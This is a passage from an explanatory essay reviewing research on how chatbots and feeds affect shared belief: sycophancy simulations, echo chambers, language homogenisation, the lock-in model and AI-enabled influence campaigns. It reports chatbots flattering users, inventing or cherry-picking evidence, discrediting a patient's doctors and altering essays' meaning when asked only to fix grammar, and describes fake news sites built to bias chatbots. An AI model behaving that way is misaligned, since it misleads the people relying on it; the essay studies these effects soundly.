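Every reply in all three rows is true. In the second row, Mara goes wrong only because she misjudges her source, as with the chatbot that agrees with everyone. The paper's title calls such a user an "ideal Bayesian", which fits her calculations but overstates how well she understands the chatbot.

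In the full simulations, the more strongly the user believes something, the more often she says it, and the chatbot supports whatever she says. Small early leanings therefore tend to grow, sometimes towards the truth and sometimes away from it. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that flattered in every reply and could invent evidence. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence helped, but false certainty still became more common as sycophancy increased, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

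Another simulated user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. She was misled much less often. But when the chatbot flattered her in 10% to 50% of its replies, she was still at higher risk than with an impartial one. Above 50%, she tended to notice and stop trusting it. A chatbot limited to true evidence misled her more often than one that could invent evidence, perhaps because cherry-picking is harder to detect than fabrication.

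The risk to a warned user is small, though. If she starts at even odds and correctly judges how likely each level of sycophancy is, probability theory implies that she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over those levels. Chandra and colleagues are right that a small risk adds up over a billion users, but their model gives more support to warnings than the paper's title suggests, provided that people understand the warnings as well as the simulated user does.

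The model also assumes that the chatbot is the user's only source of information, that every reply contains new evidence, and that she knows exactly how much each kind of evidence should count. In practice, Mara could ask a doctor, which would help her, or mistake two descriptions of one study for two studies, which would make things worse. The model leaves out the effects of mood, drugs and lost sleep.

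The user in the model also never stops responding to evidence, so she would eventually return to the truth if the chatbot became impartial. A person with a delusion, by definition, might not. The model therefore explains how someone could become confidently wrong, but not why a clinical delusion resists correction. Torres continued to spiral even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

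## Whether people still share a picture of the world

Eugene Torres came to believe things that nobody around him believed. If feeds and chatbots shifted many people's beliefs in different directions, even far less than his, those people would have fewer facts in common when they argued or voted. Some researchers worry instead that, because a few AI systems now help more than a billion people, their users may start to sound alike, and perhaps to think alike.

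*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who repeatedly use an AI assistant and adjust to its style. In the model, writers who share one assistant can converge on a single norm, while writers with personalised assistants can each settle into their own style. A company that personalised its chatbot to prevent sameness might therefore make its users more likely to drift apart. The model covers only language, though, and people who write in the same style can still hold very different beliefs.

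### Missing voices and discredited voices

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with other views. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident, while an echo chamber actively excludes those voices and teaches its members to distrust them.

Suppose Mara's feed is full of diet clips and never shows her a doctor, so she is in a bubble. Ines is in an echo chamber. She has joined a fasting group whose leader says that doctors are paid to keep people ill, and she has learned to discount doctors even though she may hear from them every week. A doctor's video could help Mara, but Ines may take it as proof that her leader was right. Pollock explains in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance* that Nguyen thinks bubbles are relatively easy to break and echo chambers are much harder to escape.

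A researcher who only counts how often people see opposing views can therefore miss an echo chamber. The distinction may also explain why cutting like-minded posts in the Facebook experiment left attitudes unchanged, since more varied posts would do little to change the minds of people who already distrust the other side. But the result would be the same if the feed had never had much effect on their attitudes.

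A chatbot can itself discredit other sources, as one did when it contradicted a manic patient's doctors. But discrediting a source can also leave people better informed, as when a professor warns her students about a fraudulent journal before they read it. An observer can't tell her class from the fasting group without checking which of them is right.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Mara, Ines and a neighbour each give a probability that most people Mara's age follow a strict diet. If that claim is false, each person's error is her Brier score with the truth counted as 0. The spread is the average squared distance between each person's probability and the group's average.

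| Three people's probabilities | Average error | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 80% | 0.247 | 0.087 |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 0.160 | 0 |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.810 | 0 |
| 0%, 10%, 20% | 0.017 | 0.007 |

The group in the third row agrees perfectly and has by far the largest error. The group in the last row disagrees a little and is nearly right. A simple identity connects the two measures:

average error = (average probability − truth)² + spread

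In the first row, this gives 0.4² + 0.087 = 0.247. If the three talked and all settled on their average of 40%, the spread would fall to zero and the average error would fall to 0.16. If a confident chatbot persuaded them all to say 90%, the spread would also fall to zero, but the average error would more than triple from 0.247.

The identity also shows why disagreement can be useful. Averaging the first group's answers gives an error of 0.16, lower than the average individual error of 0.247. Averaging helps because the three people make different mistakes. If they had all taken their answer from the same chatbot, asking three people would be no better than asking one.

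### How researchers measure shared belief

Researchers usually ask factual questions and compare groups' answers. If 70% of one party's supporters and 40% of the other's say that unemployment rose last year, the gap is 30 points. But *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, points out that respondents may believe one answer and give another to support their party, which political scientists call cheerleading. They may also make up an answer on the spot, much as Slovic's gamblers made up prices for their bets.

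When researchers pay for correct answers, people who cheerlead for their party give up money. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) also paid people for saying "don't know". Suppose a question has four options, and a researcher pays $1 for the correct one and 40 cents for "don't know". A blind guess earns 25 cents on average, so people with no idea do better to say "don't know". Once they are more than 40% sure of an answer, they can expect to earn more by giving it.

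In two experiments, Bullock and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers and for admitting ignorance sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. They concluded that the gap in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real". Their participants knew little about politics but often recognised how little they knew. This suggests that unpaid surveys exaggerate how differently the two parties' supporters see the world. False answers given out of party loyalty can still do harm, because listeners may believe them. The experiments are also more than a decade old, so they are better evidence of the flaws in surveys than of the size of the gap today.

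Researchers test whether people know what others believe by asking one group to predict another's answers and comparing the predictions with the real ones. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports such a test with 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans. Participants answered six questions about buying environmentally friendly products, then estimated how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by 1.49 standard deviations, a very large error. They thought the average Republican opposed green products, but the average was moderately in favour. Republicans misjudged Democrats by only 0.24 standard deviations.

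The same research used chatbots that played a supporter of the other party. The Republican chatbot was far more accurate about Republicans than the Democrats were, so Democrats who moved towards its answers became more accurate. Republicans had much less to learn from the Democratic chatbot because their views of Democrats were already nearly right. AI can therefore improve people's knowledge of one another when it is more accurate than they are. The survey covered only one subject, and Democrats may not be the less accurate party on other subjects.

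Platforms can measure overlap in what people see more easily than overlap in what they believe, because they already have the viewing records. A common score divides the number of items both people saw by the number that at least one of them saw. If Mara and her neighbour each watch 100 clips and have 20 in common, their overlap is 20/180, or about 11%. But this score is a poor substitute for measuring beliefs. Two people can learn the same facts from different newspapers, or read the same article and trust it to different degrees. In the Meta experiments, the chronological feed considerably changed what people saw but did not detectably change their political knowledge.

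### How AI changes speech and writing

There is better evidence that AI makes people's language more alike. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) looks for this effect in speech, where people can't paste in a chatbot's sentences. It now uses transcripts of 824,634 podcast episodes that sounded unscripted, dating from 2017 to April 2026. To find the words ChatGPT uses unusually often, the researchers had it edit human writing and recorded which words it added. "Delve" ranked at or near the top.

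As a baseline for each word, they combined other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, weighted so that their combined use matched the word's trend before ChatGPT's release. The combination's later use estimates how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. Compared with this baseline, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes between the 13th and 18th months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

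The rise of "delve" didn't last, and by the end of the period the word appeared in 15% fewer science and technology episodes than expected. Newer models use it less, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began avoiding it once it was widely known as a sign of AI. Less notorious words, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed more common.

In an experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for each thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, but a chatbot can talk to hundreds of millions of people.

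*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) explains why language models might make people's writing and thinking more alike. A model that predicts the next word favours common continuations over rare ones, and training on human approval seems to reduce variety further. People then absorb the model's style, and their writing becomes training data for the next model. Sourati and colleagues expect this to benefit English-speaking, richer and more powerful groups, whose writing is over-represented in the training data.

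### How alike chatbots' answers are

Using chatbots would make people more alike only if the chatbots gave similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations. They used software to score how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Models from different companies also gave similar replies. Two models from the same developer produced an identical motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

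The best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues report that the replies fell into two visible clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in this evidence. Jiang and colleagues reported how similar replies to unrelated requests are as a reference for the scale, but acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline. Any two answers to the same question will be more alike than answers to different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of replies that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8, so a high score alone doesn't mean that two replies share an idea.

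Some of the effect survives this criticism. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. In 750 new replies about time, from 15 models, 80.5% compared it to a river. But time was among the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and changing the wording of the request reliably produced more varied replies. Neither team asked people for metaphors. Many people would probably choose a river too, so it is unclear how much less varied the models' replies are than their users' would be.

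### Whether similar wording means similar belief

People can change their wording, such as saying "mug" instead of "cup", without changing what they believe. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a separate analysis of 880,000 texts, in which Sourati and others found that AI made writing more uniform but left its core content the same. If that were true everywhere, the uniformity would be a loss for literature and for people whose way of speaking is part of who they are, but it would have little to do with reality coherence.

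Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found changes in meaning as well. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave a random 55 of them access to a chatbot. Extensive use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. However, participants decided how much to use the chatbot, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them, so it may not have caused all of the neutrality.

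Their second test avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using the comments that a human expert had given the students. The models changed the essays more than the students had, and all in a similar direction, while the students' own revisions went in many directions. This happened even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because their benefits didn't outweigh their drawbacks. A model's revision said instead that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps".

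These results concern texts, and a writer may keep her original opinion after a model edits her essay. But her readers see only the edited version. If many people publish opinions blander than the ones they hold, people will underestimate how much they disagree with each other. The writers' own opinions may also change, since in the experiments on opinions, people who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position.

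AI can also narrow the range of ideas people produce while benefiting each person who uses it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a finding that researchers who use AI publish more and are cited more, while scientists as a whole study a narrower range of topics. Because each person benefits, no single writer or scientist has a reason to stop using AI. However, *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most studies of sameness compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. Most users combine their own writing with AI's, and there is much less evidence about that.

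### The lock-in model

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if a chatbot and its users keep learning from each other. They use "lock-in" for a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

In their model, a group tries to estimate an unknown number, such as the share of people Mara's age who diet. Everyone makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement in each round. Users also hear the chatbot's estimate, and the chatbot hears theirs. Each gives more weight to an estimate that comes with more confidence, and confidence grows as follows:

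user's new confidence = confidence from her own measurements + λ₂ × chatbot's last confidence

chatbot's new confidence = confidence from its own measurements + λ₁ × sum of users' last confidence

Here λ₂ is how much each user trusts the chatbot, and λ₁ is how much weight the chatbot gives each user. A value of 1 means trusting the other party's belief as much as one's own. Users mistakenly treat the chatbot's confidence as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own.

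When the chatbot becomes one unit more confident, each user gains λ₂ units of confidence. In a group of N, made up of the chatbot and N − 1 users, the chatbot then gets back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's estimate settles on the truth if this number is 1 or less, and almost surely settles on something false if it is greater than 1.

With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.05, only a quarter of the extra confidence returns, so the effect shrinks with each round. With both at 0.2, four times the original extra confidence returns in the first round and sixteen times in the second. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they can't keep up with this growth. The group ends up certain of whatever its earliest measurements suggested.

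The theorem shows that the group's answer will be "false" in the sense that it will miss the exact truth, but the error may be small. If 100 users' first measurements averaged out close to the truth, they could lock in an answer that is almost right.

The result also depends on how λ₁ changes as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues call their condition weak because, with 100 users, each kind of trust need only exceed 0.1. But if the chatbot gave each of the 100 users a weight of 1/100, it would return only λ₂ units, so lock-in would require users to trust the chatbot more than themselves. The same would be true for a group of any size if each user's weight were one divided by the number of users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to discount each voice more in a larger group. They also list forces the model omits, such as fact-checking and abilities that AI doesn't learn from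 people.

They next simulated 100 people with a small language model. Each simulated person held an opinion taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of views. Since the same model played every person and the authority, the convergence may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

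Their test on real data used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. The researchers sorted the concepts in users' messages into a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts tended to be. In their main analysis, which covered concepts about morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.

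They also checked whether the trend turned downwards when a new version of a model replaced the old one, as it might if the new version had learned from users' recent messages. On the main measure, it did at all three updates they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, neither of which was the main measure.

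Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. An update might change which tasks people bring to a chatbot. The measure also tracks what people mention, not which side they take. Two users who ask about abortion from opposite sides would look alike. A user who moved from abortion to tax policy would look different even if none of their opinions had changed. The study is weak evidence that users' concerns narrowed and almost no evidence on whether their beliefs converged.

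### Dismissing a true story as fake

Convincing fakes can also make people doubt what is real. A mayor who knows that voters have heard about faked recordings can call a genuine one fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested this in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. They say the lie could work by making people unsure what to believe, or by rallying supporters against opponents who supposedly invented the story.

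Both versions of the lie raised support for politicians facing a scandal, and they worked better than staying silent or apologising. Schiff and colleagues found that they were effective against written reports but largely ineffective against video. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the gain in support.

The result for video is reassuring only as long as people think video is hard to fake, and the experiments predate the AI video tools of 2026. The false claims did not reduce people's general trust in the media. This is evidence against the idea that one such claim makes people doubt everything, but a survey experiment can't show the effect of hearing such claims for years.

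### AI-made influence campaigns

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert campaigns whose operators had used ChatGPT. OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, the first time it had reported campaigns it considered high-impact, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. They recruited local staff, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and wrote much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

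Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did.

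These campaigns therefore reached people mainly through editors and researchers whom readers already trusted, not because text was easy to produce. OpenAI said that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. A follower count is also only an upper limit on how many people read an article, and doesn't measure how many believed it. The operators claimed successes in reports to their superiors, but they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. However, OpenAI is best placed to see campaigns that use its own products, and may miss those that rely on other models.

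A newer tactic is to write for chatbots instead of people. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) reports on a network of fake local news sites covering 14 American states. Researchers say its purpose is to make chatbots favour certain candidates. Such a site could succeed without any human readers if a chatbot repeated its claims to voters. The claims would also be harder for voters to judge, because they may trust a chatbot's summary of an unfamiliar website they would otherwise distrust.

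### Culture made increasingly by AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, makes a much broader argument about how people could lose influence over society. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part. A song or a slogan spreads only if people like it enough to repeat it, and a custom that ruins its followers tends to die out. If AI systems increasingly write the songs, choose which ones to play and discuss them with listeners, the spread of ideas can depend less on whether they are good for people.

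People could gradually lose influence without any hostile AI system or single breakthrough. Each step can look sensible because the AI is cheaper or better than the person it replaces. Kulveit and colleagues think this gradual loss could end in an existential catastrophe, and they call for research, regulation and international coordination to prevent it.

This argument is a reason to look beyond individual false beliefs. Mara could check every claim in her feed and still be surrounded by stories that weren't written by people who cared about them. But people remain the audience for most culture, and they resist AI's influence on it, as speakers seem to have done when "delve" became known as a chatbot's word. That was easy because the word was conspicuous and simple to give up. In the synonym experiment, hardly anyone noticed the chatbot's word choices, so people had no reason to resist them.

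*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people slowly lose power. People who see institutions failing them may vote, strike or change the law long before they lose the ability to. Defenders of these scenarios have to explain why those responses would come too late or fail. Work on language and lock-in supports the claim that there is feedback between people and AI, but it is far from showing that this feedback leads to an irreversible loss of control.

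### The case that the alarm is overstated

Several findings suggest that the danger to shared belief is smaller than public debate implies. Untrustworthy sources normally made up only a small share of what participants in the Meta experiments saw on Facebook. The gap between the parties' answers shrinks when researchers pay for correct ones. People ignored or never read most of the comments that the Iranian operators generated. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the number and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they change public opinion.

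These findings are mostly about averages and older technology. Average exposure can be low even when a few people see a great deal, as with toxic posts in India. Newer experiments found that a conversation with a chatbot changes people's opinions more than reading a message does, so evidence about posts may underestimate chatbots' influence.

Exaggerating the danger also does harm. Suppose that 2 of every 100 news reports Mara reads are false. If she believes everything, she makes 2 mistakes. After a frightening campaign about fakes, she rejects one of the 2 false reports but also a tenth of the 98 true ones, so she makes about 11 mistakes. She would also be more likely to believe a politician who calls a true report fake. The campaign could still be worthwhile if rejecting the false report prevented more harm than rejecting the true ones caused, for example if the false report would have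 persuaded her to stop taking a medicine.
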